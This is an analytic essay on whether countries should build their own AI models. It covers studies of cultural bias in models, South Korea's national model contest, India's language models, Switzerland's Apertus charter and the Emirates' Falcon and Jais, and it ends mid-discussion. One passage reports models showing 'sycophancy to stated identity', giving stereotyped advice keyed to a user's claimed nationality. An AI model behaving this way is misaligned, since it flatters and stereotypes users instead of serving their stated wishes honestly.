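# Should each nation or culture have its own AI models with its own values?

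## The call for national models, and whose values AI carries now

A national model is a language model that domestic institutions build, usually with public money, and present as the country's own. South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all have them. Governments that pay for these models tend to give several reasons, such as security, jobs and less dependence on a few American and Chinese suppliers. Many also argue that a model from abroad brings foreign values, and that people who rely on it for advice and schooling may slowly adopt those values.

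The best-known advocate of this last argument is Jensen Huang, founder and chief executive of NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. In February 2024 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, because AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". According to Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own account of the event, Huang advised developing countries to start by building a large language model from their own language and cultural data, and said this was "not that costly" and "not that hard". At Davos in January 2026 he called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource". He also argued that open models had made it feasible for countries to build their own AI, according to the Indian news agency ANI in *Jensen Huang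 Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026).

NVIDIA sells the hardware that such a country would have to buy. In the quarter that NVIDIA reported in November 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue. On the day of the Dubai speech, a subsidiary of the emirate's electricity and water authority announced that it would build a data centre with the company. A critical ICTworks article is titled *Sovereign AI Is a NVIDIA Sales Channel Using Development Language*. NVIDIA's commercial interest may explain why Huang presents culture and hardware as a single purchase, though it does not refute his argument.

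NVIDIA has since edited its account of the speech. The heading was "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI" in a copy stored in December 2025 and "Every Country Needs AI" in NVIDIA's version of August 2026. NVIDIA also replaced "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country" in its description of what Huang said, but left his quoted words unchanged. The edits are weak evidence of a change in policy, since the company still uses the old phrase elsewhere, for instance in a May 2026 post on its *Sovereign AI* page for developers. But the two phrases differ in meaning, because a country can have AI adapted to it without owning any.

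### Control of computers and control of values

Sovereign AI, in the broadest sense, is AI that a country builds or controls itself. The term is ambiguous partly because "AI" may refer to chips and data centres, data, companies or models. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes a hard sense, in which every component is domestic, from a soft one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over the foreign suppliers it depends on. Few countries could afford the hard version. Governments also want different things from sovereignty. Chile and Taiwan are funding their own open models to pursue cultural autonomy, while France and Brazil are building their capacity to regulate.

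CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that nearly every real case is "partial sovereignty", with some layers of the AI system at home and others abroad. In one of its examples, the Chinese company Zhipu markets "sovereign" infrastructure to foreign governments. They host the system on their own soil, but the model inside it is still Chinese. Hosting gives these governments control of the building and the data, but no say in how the model answers questions about divorce, for example.

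Two large programmes with "sovereign" in their names have little to do with values. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which Stanford HAI puts at £500 million, invests in British companies and gives them time on national supercomputers. Kendall, the technology minister, did not mention the values of models in her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026). Canada's strategy commits 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years to domestic computing capacity, according to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Either country could fully meet its aims even if its citizens kept using an American chatbot.

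### Where values enter a model

A language model picks up values in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. This can happen without anyone intending it. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) points out that advice in English comes largely from self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, which lean heavily towards individual choice. A model trained on such text will tend to emphasise individual choice when asked about an unhappy marriage.

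Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Typically, people write sample answers or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they wrote or chose. Some developers also train the model to follow a written list of principles. This stage brings in the raters' tastes and the company's views on what makes a good answer and what the model should refuse.

Finally, an operator can add rules without changing the trained model, either as standing instructions that the user never sees or as a separate filter that blocks certain questions and answers. Values set this way are the easiest to add and remove. OpenAI has written rules on how far a global model may be adapted to one country, a process called localisation.

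For a government, the difference is mainly cost. If it objects only to a filter, it can take an open-weight model, whose learned settings are public, and run it without the filter. If it objects to the post-training, it can redo that stage for far less than pretraining costs. Concern about values is a reason to build a model from scratch only if the unwanted values come from pretraining and survive whatever later training the country can afford.

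### What the models answer by default

A model's default values are the views it expresses when nobody tells it which country or culture to speak for. To find them, Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire that social scientists use on people. Its 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, among them individualism, acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty. Each model filled it in 50 times with no country named, and 50 times for each of six countries. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps on the six dimensions:

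D = |m₁ − c₁| + |m₂ − c₂| + … + |m₆ − c₆|

where m stands for the model's scores and c for the scores of the country's people. Luther and Brown treat an average gap below 15 points per dimension (a total under 90) as a strong match, and one below 20 (a total under 120) as a soft match.

| Model | Nearest of the six countries by default | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52.1 |
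| Llama 3.1 | Iran | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 107.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114.2 |
| Mistral Large | no match under 120 | – |

Five of the eight models were closest to the United States in their values, and the closest was a Chinese model. DeepSeek's two models were also the furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's alignment follows its training data rather than its country of origin.

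The Iranian results call for some caution. Iran's published scores lie mostly towards the middle of Hofstede's scales, so a model that gives middling answers will land near Iran whatever its values are. This explanation is more likely than that Meta, the American company behind Llama, built a model with an Iranian outlook. The same effect could produce a match with any other country in the table, though it would be harder to notice.

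Two months later, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite headline result in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They took 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating site, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. Each statement had a score for what agreement implies on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, and the team counts disagreement as greater acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do, so the team concludes that models reflect the countries that made them.

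That comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups disagreed. This selection guarantees a gap, but not that the gap will be in the expected direction all six times, so the result is still informative. A second weakness is that the four models being tested also scored the statements, though people checked a sample of 56.

When Negru and colleagues put all the statements back in, DeepSeek no longer fitted the Chinese profile. It scored about as low as the American models on acceptance of hierarchy and highest of the four models on indulgence. Qwen fitted the Chinese profile throughout. The two studies therefore agree about DeepSeek, and their main findings differ largely because Luther and Brown did not test Qwen. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind, or that the two models reflect different sides of a mixed culture.

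Either way, a model's nationality is a poor guide to its answers. The studies don't establish which stage of training is responsible for the slant in those answers. Luther and Brown blame the training data. Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more likely source, because nobody could easily slant a collection of text as large as the web on purpose. But such a collection can be slanted without anyone intending it, and neither team compared the same model before and after post-training, which could settle the question. Until someone does, a ministry choosing between cheaply adapting an existing model and building an expensive new one risks spending money on the wrong option.

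### Steering one model for everyone

Even if AI models do lean toward American values, the obvious reply to a government that wants its own model is that one global model can change its outlook on request at almost no cost.

Writing to a model in another language does not seem to be enough to change the values it expresses. Negru and colleagues put their statements in both English and Chinese and found few significant shifts, chiefly on two dimensions for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek-R1. They used Google Translate for the Chinese, and no Chinese speaker checked it. Language does affect answers about disputed inventions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 such inventions in twelve languages and collected 75,896 usable answers. Asked in Russian who invented the radio, the models named Alexander Popov 85% of the time, compared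 with about half the time in other languages. Across the inventions, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of that name appearing by about 80%, though Bell and Newton came up almost regardless of the language. Changing the language may therefore alter which account of history a user gets more readily than it alters the model's stance on hierarchy or duty.

Cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to take a particular country's outlook, does more. In Luther and Brown's test, it reduced the total distance from the targets for all six countries in seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, just under a quarter. (The paper gives 31%, which is the fall divided by the lower figure.) Llama 3.1 got worse, moving away from the target for five of the six countries.

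Some odd failures don't show up in the totals. When asked to answer as French people would, the models as a group moved further from France, and every one ended up nearer to the United States. For Japan and China, the distance fell by 19% and 17%, but both countries remained hard to match. DeepSeek-V3's distance from China fell from 314 to 189, which is still more than 30 points per dimension, and none of the eight models matched China strongly.

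Jeripity Venkata's audit of April 2026 offers better support for steering, and it tested the advice models give instead of their answers to a questionnaire. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as one about a newly married woman whose husband and both families expect her to quit her job. Some versions included a sentence like "I am from India". Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average was 4.23 in English with no country stated, 4.40 when the user claimed to be from Germany, and 3.05 when the user claimed to be from India.

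He reports the size of the shift as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and a negative value here means a shift towards the collectivist end. Stating a country gave −1.21 for Gemini, −0.61 for GPT-5.4 and −0.55 for Claude. These effects are substantial for one short sentence, but imprecise. The comparison uses only ten baseline answers per model, all of which count as answers to an American, and the 95% interval for Claude runs from −1.35 to 0.13, which includes zero. The judging models' instructions also included the user's country, so part of the shift may come from the scoring.

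Even with the country stated, the advice stayed on the individualist side in most cases. Across the whole audit, it was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, would predict, and the gap was widest for Nigeria. This figure is less reliable than the shift, because the audit's rescaling gives China exactly 1.00 on attitudes to authority and Mexico exactly 5.00, supposedly the two ends of the survey's answer scale. Taken literally, those scores mean that every respondent in each country gave the same extreme answer, which does not happen in real surveys.

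A model that responds to "I am from India" may only be telling users what their stated nationality suggests they want to hear, a habit researchers call "sycophancy." Jeripity Venkata uses the phrase "sycophancy to stated identity" for GPT-5.4, whose answers depended on the country named and not detectably on the language. All three models advised users from Japan as if they were more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest. Luther and Brown similarly found that when models were prompted to be Japanese, their answers became very strict about company rules and placed little value on free time, which resembles how old English-language books portrayed Japan.

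It is also unclear whether a correct average would help. The woman in the dilemma has already written that she does not want to give up her career. If the word "India" makes the advice less supportive of her, the advice may be giving more weight to her husband's culture than to her own wishes. But a sensible friend would also want to know where she lives, because the consequences of defying both families vary from place to place. The audit cannot distinguish good judgement from stereotype here, because nobody from the ten countries judged the answers.

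All of this assumes that the tests measure something stable, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give reasons to doubt it in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. Answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cultural prompting also performed poorly. With a standard prompt, models were on average about six times as far from the human answers as people of different countries were from one another, and a prompt optimised on real survey answers only reduced this to about twice as far.

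They also retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The model ranked countries when the answer scale had no midpoint, but when it could answer "no preference", it chose that answer in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are worthless, and the models they tested date from 2024. Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas also avoid multiple choice, so the order of the options cannot explain the individualist lean in the advice. That general tendency is probably real, but the exact distances between a model and a country deserve little confidence. That uncertainty weakens the claim that a global model can take on any culture when told to. It equally weakens any ministry's use of a survey score to prove that its own model shares the nation's values, a claim that a team at Seoul National University has tested on several national models.

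## South Korea and India: does a home-built model serve its country better?

South Korea is choosing its national model through a public contest. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the science ministry launched the project in June 2025 with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained, and to give the remaining teams more training chips.

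Each round carries 100 points: 40 for benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), 35 for a panel of experts and 25 for users. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes the first round. The benchmarks covered maths, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety, along with 13 widely used international tests. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. The users, 49 people with specialist experience of AI, including start-up founders, rated how usable and cost-efficient the models were. LG won with 90.2 points.

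### What made a model Korean

The ministry disqualified Naver, one of South Korea's best-known technology companies, in January 2026 because its model was not original enough. To pass the technical test of independence, a team must train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and training process, though it may use open-source tools. The policy test requires that no outside licence limit the country's control of the model, and the ethical test requires the developer to be transparent and obey open-source licences.

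Naver failed the technical test because it had used open-source encoders without wiping their learned settings and retraining them on its own data. These encoders turn video and sound into numbers a language model can process. Their licences allowed Naver to use them this way, but Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said a team that starts from an existing open model must completely reset its learned settings and rebuild them. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin.

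This definition concerns where a model's parts come from and has very little to do with the content of its answers. A video encoder is unlikely to contain foreign views on marriage or hierarchy. A team could pass the technical test with a model trained mostly on English web pages, provided it gathered the pages itself. It would fail if it took an American open-weight model and spent its whole budget on having thousands of Koreans correct the answers.

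None of the scoring criteria that the ministry has announced rewarded Korean values either. The closest was performance in Korean, for which the ministry praised SK Telecom in the second round. That round also added a public panel. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants, and 185 of them took part. Their ratings were worth 10 points and, according to Ryu, did not affect which teams advanced. The panel rated how usable and effective the models were, but nobody asked it about questions of values, such as what a Korean model should say to a woman whose husband's family wants her to give up her job.

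### Falling short of the target

Motif Technologies, a start-up, took one of the vacant places in the second round. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). The ministry called Motif's model the best from any country other than the United States and China, but then eliminated the company in August 2026.

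Ryu said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, since the ministry had published only averages and the gaps between the top and bottom teams. The ministry's decision can be defended, because a model that few people use does little for the country. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage was working with the web portal Daum and a Korean chip maker. But the contest was meant to find Korea's most capable model, and the ministry eliminated the one with the highest score on the main international index.

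Even Motif was well short of the target. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63 at the time, and Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) put the 95% target at just over 57, though 95% of the top score would be nearly 60. Motif had reached about 75% of the top score and LG about half. Ryu said the gap had narrowed since the first round, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since August.

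The government has responded by planning a second, much larger project, investing 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier model from 2027, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Of this, 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The state would take a stake, and the companies would have to raise matching private money. By comparison, each of the three teams left in the contest gets about 1,000 older NVIDIA chips, and the ministry estimates the cost for all three at 120 billion won for six months.

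Ryu does not expect even this to produce a model equal to the American ones. He called competing on equal terms with America's richest companies unrealistic, according to 안 (2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. He thought that with matching private investment, Korea could aim for something close to the best Chinese open models. That target is sensible, but it complicates the argument from cost, since anyone can already download leading Chinese open-weight models. Korea's gain would be ownership and the ability to make the next version.

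The money has not yet arrived and is due to come from a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026 after cutting the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The cut may not have affected the AI project. 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026) reports that eleven programmes, including marriage and childbirth grants, moved out of the fund. The original contest continues, with two finalists due in February 2027.

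A less prominent item in the government's budget proposal may matter more for values. The proposal set aside 250 billion won for a public service called "AI for Everyone", according to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The service will offer chatbots that run on Korean models, with capacity for about ten million users a day. At that scale, a model's default advice on family or work could have a real influence, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that advice.

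### Testing home models against foreign ones

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University tested the belief that a home-built model understands its country best. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions about six countries, with the questions about each country in that country's language. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

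The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the five countries other than the United States. Llama 3 here is the small version, with 8 billion parameters (learned settings).

| Questions about | Home or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85 | 82 | 46 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 72 | 88 | 38 |
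| Thailand | Typhoon (SCBX) | 46 | 73 | 47 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3 (AI Sweden) | 61 | 95 | 62 |

Only Alibaba's model beat GPT-4o on questions about its home country. Naver's model scored 71.7% on Korean questions, compared with GPT-4o's 87.6%, which is evidence against the idea that a Korean company's model will know Korea best. Naver's model still came second of the ten, about 15 points ahead of the large French and Chinese models. Its Korean training probably helped, but not enough to make up for whatever advantages OpenAI had in scale and technique.

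Comparing Naver with OpenAI doesn't separate the value of local training from the general strength of the developer. The Thai and Nordic models allow a cleaner comparison because their makers started from Llama 3 and trained it further on local text, so any gain over Llama 3 should come from that extra training. Both models scored slightly lower than Llama 3 on the exams. The percentages fit sets of 227 Thai and 101 Norwegian questions, which would mean the Thai model got three fewer questions right than Llama 3 and the Nordic model one fewer. Gaps this small are better read as no improvement than as evidence that local training did harm.

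Native speakers also rated longer answers for fit with social norms, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. One prompt asked how a business visitor to Thailand should avoid offensive physical contact, given that Thai custom treats some parts of the body as high and others as low. The Thai model scored 3.0 and unmodified Llama 3 scored 3.5. For Norway, the Nordic model scored 1.8 and Llama 3 scored 2.9. Raters put GPT-4o ahead of Naver's model in Korean (4.8 to 4.3) and ahead of both Alibaba models in Chinese, even though an Alibaba model had scored highest on the Chinese exam. A model's score on factual questions about a culture seems to be only a partial guide to how fitting members of that culture find its answers.

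The best result for a national model came in creative writing, where each model continued a passage from a well-known novel. Korean raters scored Naver's model higher than GPT-4o on cultural fit, 4.7 to 4.3. But there were only 15 raters for all six countries. The Korean story scores are all multiples of a third, which suggests there were three Korean raters. If so, one point from one rater would account for the difference.

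The adapted models were also less safe than the model they came from.

These results are a reason to test a national model's cultural skill rather than assume it, but they are weak evidence about the current Korean entries. The models tested date from 2024 and differ greatly in size, and the "Nordic" model came from Sweden but was tested on a Norwegian exam. More important for this debate, the exams measure knowledge of a culture, not adherence to its values. A model can correctly answer every question about Joseon holidays and still give individualist advice about a marriage. The ratings come closer to measuring values, though their prompts concern things like manners, taboos and food more than moral disagreements.

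Chae and colleagues cite Naous and others (2024), who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text. If that holds more widely, a government could pay for an entirely domestic set of training data and still not remove the bias it objects to.

### India and the case for languages

India has a reason to build its own models that doesn't apply to Korea. Many of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution have little text online for a global model to learn from. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share, about 44%, was for computing power.

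Two of the resulting models appeared in February 2026. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, released Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and covers all 22 languages. The consortium emphasises training on Indian data. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, released a model with 105 billion parameters, which it trained from scratch on web text, code, mathematics and material in Indian languages. The government had selected Sarvam to build a sovereign model and allotted it 4,096 NVIDIA chips for six months.

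Sarvam has also tried the cheaper approach of adapting an existing model. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, based on a model by the French company Mistral, and reported an average gain of about 20% over the original on Indian-language tests. Sarvam was assessing its own product, but its result conflicts with the Thai and Nordic ones. Adaptation probably works for some developers and not others, so the Thai and Nordic models should not be taken to represent the whole method. Chae and colleagues included no Indian model. A similar test comparing Sarvam's two models with Mistral's original would help the Indian government judge what building from scratch had achieved.

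The language argument for home-built models does not depend on whether they reflect local values better. Chae and colleagues found that small models without substantial training in a language wrote it badly. Korean raters complained of awkward phrasing and mistranslation in Llama 3, and Thai raters found one of Mistral's models repetitive and often irrelevant. For a speaker of a language that global companies neglect, a mediocre local model may be the first usable one. But this is a reason to fund language data and training, which a global or adapted model could also use.

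### Building or adopting

Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys and the architect of India's digital identity system, made the best-known case against India building its own large models. In October 2024 he argued that India should leave them to Silicon Valley companies with billions to spend, use those companies' models to generate training data, and quickly build small models for Indian needs. He was speaking at an event held by Meta, which has an interest in this argument, as NVIDIA has in Huang's, because it gives away its Llama models and would like Indian developers to use them. The economics are still sound, provided that foreign companies keep releasing good models on acceptable terms.

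Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public models on several tests. It changed many people's idea of what it costs to build a model. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's base model, V3, at about $5.6 million. On 27 January 2025 NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value. A Chinese company under American chip restrictions had apparently built a strong model for a few million dollars, which suggested that a government could too. On 30 January India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build a large model of its own.

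The figure covered much less than many people assumed. DeepSeek had multiplied the chip hours of V3's final training run by a notional rental price of $2 an hour, leaving out its earlier research and failed experiments. A country starting from nothing has to pay for those too. Korea's 4.7 trillion won is about 600 times DeepSeek's figure, though it would buy chips that can train many models. A government could take the news as proof that it could afford to build a strong model. But because DeepSeek published R1's weights, a government could also conclude that it no longer needed to build one.

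Japan has spread its money more widely. Its economy ministry launched the GENIAC programme in February 2024 to subsidise computing for AI developers, and supported ten projects in the first round and twenty in the second. Preferred Networks trained a model from scratch, while another company, ABEJA, adapted one of Mistral's. Japan therefore never had to decide whether an adapted model was Japanese enough, and no company has had to be the national champion. But no team gets as many chips as Korea's ministry now thinks a frontier model requires.

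### Is the money wasted?

The South Korean government had put about 200 billion won into the contest before it began to reconsider the design, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). Officials said they were reconsidering because American and Chinese models had advanced. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that those models were already advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

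The frontier project may make the sovereign model contest redundant. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says that companies and public bodies will probably choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which leaves little reason to keep funding the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying twice for the same data. 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports that in October 2026 the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the frontier project's total at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it private, and complained that the ministry had not even produced the document proposing it. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the ministry had handed over every official record and that the form of the investment was still undecided.

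Bae defends the contest by arguing that industry does not always need the largest model, and often needs one that is cheap, fast, secure and suited to a particular job. That is true, though adapting an open-weight model could meet many of the same needs. The better defence is that the contest helps Korea develop skilled engineers. Even an industry official who criticised it told Nam that it had widened the pool of talent, and Motif's score of 47 suggests that Korea now has engineers who can train a strong model. A country that only adapts other people's models will struggle to acquire that expertise, though its value is hard to measure.

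The other half of the reply is that a foreign company, or its government, could cut off a service that Korean hospitals and ministries depend on. An open-weight model reduces this risk because nobody can take back a copy already running on Korean machines, but its developer can decline to publish the next one. Korea would then need people who know how to train a replacement. It would also need chips, and the frontier project plans to buy all 10,000 of its chips from NVIDIA.

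## Switzerland, the Emirates and China: who decides what a nation's values are?

South Korea's science ministry checked where the parts of its models came from but did not say which values a Korean model should hold. The researchers who built Switzerland's national model wrote down its values and published them. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly sought help from an American company. China makes companies test their models against official values before release.

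### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the AI model Apertus. The research network behind it had received grants of ten million chip hours a year on a public supercomputer, partly to "protect Switzerland's digital sovereignty", according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). Anyone can download the model's learned settings, its training code and the scripts that prepare its training data, so outsiders can trace, almost step by step, how particular values got into it.

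The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes a Swiss AI Charter that the team based on the country's constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism, multilingualism and consensus-building. Most of its eleven articles would suit any country, such as those requiring a model to be accurate, refuse harmful requests and admit that it is an AI. The seventh article, on collective decisions, is the most recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Preferring gradual change is a political position, even though other clauses call for neutrality. Swiss women, for example, might have disagreed with it, since they gained the national vote only in 1971.

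After writing the articles, the team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each one, and counted only the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Among those who gave an opinion, agreement ranged from 92.6% to 99.4%. (The team gives an average of 97.3%, but its eleven figures average 96.4%.) Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. But few people anywhere would object to a chatbot using verified facts, and the team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland for comparison. When residents ranked the articles by importance, the one on facts and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and the one on collective decision-making was among the lowest.

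The residents could approve or reject the text but did not write it. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, describes the Charter as "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". The team plans to open it to wider participation.

### A Chinese judge of Swiss values

Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute involved in the project, said the aim was for the model to give answers in line with the principles of Swiss democracy, and that its responses were checked to reinforce the good ones (USI's *Apertus* (2025)). Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the responses to contested questions.

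The team first used Qwen to pick out controversial prompts from its training material, then added others from collections of contentious conversations. This produced 72,698 controversial prompts, about one in six. Qwen's sorting matched human labels 73% of the time, but the volunteers who supplied those labels agreed unanimously on whether a prompt was controversial only 52% of the time. For the remaining prompts, an off-the-shelf scoring model rated the answers without reference to the Charter.

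For each controversial prompt, several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers, often in the voice of an invented person, and Apertus wrote ten of its own. Qwen then read the full Charter, the question and one answer, and had to reply with a number from 1 to 9 and no explanation. The team didn't simply take the number Qwen chose. It used the probability Qwen gave to each possible number:

s = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 9·p₉

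Qwen also compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them. Each answer's reward was its percentile, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that it equalled or beat. Training then made Apertus more likely to produce high-percentile answers and less likely to produce low-percentile ones.

One question that the team gives as an example of a highly contested one is whether parents should have the right to take their children out of certain lessons. Suppose one answer states flatly that parents' wishes come first. A second sets out the interests of parents, children and the school, says openly that they conflict, and suggests deciding locally. The Charter favours the second, because it calls for openness about conflicts of values and for local decisions. If Qwen gives the second answer a 20% chance of a 7, 50% of an 8 and 30% of a 9, its score is 8.1. The first might get 5.2. If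 the second equals or beats nine of Apertus's ten answers and the first only two, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. (These scores are invented to show the arithmetic.)

Swiss institutions have been less even-handed about one version of this question. Authorities in Basel fined Muslim parents who kept their daughters out of mixed swimming lessons, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had not violated the parents' religious freedom. An answer could score well under the Charter without reflecting the Swiss authorities' position, because the Charter mostly describes how the Swiss conduct an argument and covers much less of what they have concluded.

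There is also little evidence that Qwen can recognise Swiss values. The team tested it by having Qwen make good answers progressively worse and checking whether the scores fell. They asked for flaws such as wrong facts, typos, bad logic and missing sections, but never for a well-written answer that contradicted the Charter. The test therefore shows that Qwen can spot bad work, but not that it can tell a federalist answer from a centralist one. Negru and colleagues found that an earlier Qwen model fitted the Chinese cultural profile throughout, so the scoring is worth repeating with judge models from other countries. Schlag's presentation describes a "diversity" of open-weight judges, which would reduce the risk if they disagree about values.

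### What people use Apertus for

Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that by September 2026 Apertus had passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino chose it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers from its migration office. A Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

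Apertus is not yet a popular source of advice. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with the model, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Liip, a Zurich agency, had not used it for any client because it didn't seem ready. The developers reply that they wanted to give others a foundation to build on and never meant to rival ChatGPT. By that measure they have done reasonably well. But translation and document search rarely raise the kinds of questions the Charter was written for, and a Swiss teenager who wants advice about her parents will probably ask an American chatbot.

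### The Emirates: from building models to negotiating with OpenAI

The Emirates started by building their own model. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. It brought the country prestige, but it was trained mostly on English web pages and did not support Arabic. The institute released an Arabic version two years later.

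Jais, which followed in August 2023, had a clearer cultural purpose. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, built it with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, complained that the industry's big companies did not serve Arabic at all, according to Techmgzn's *UAE Company G42 Will Soon Launch Three ChatGPT Platforms*. The developers trained Jais from scratch on 395 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Good Arabic text was scarce, so only 116 billion tokens were Arabic, and twice as many were English. If a model's values come from pretraining, Jais may have absorbed from the English text many of the values it was supposed to replace. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM began at the state's data and AI authority and now powers a chatbot that the state-owned company Humain promotes for its grasp of Islamic and Middle Eastern culture.

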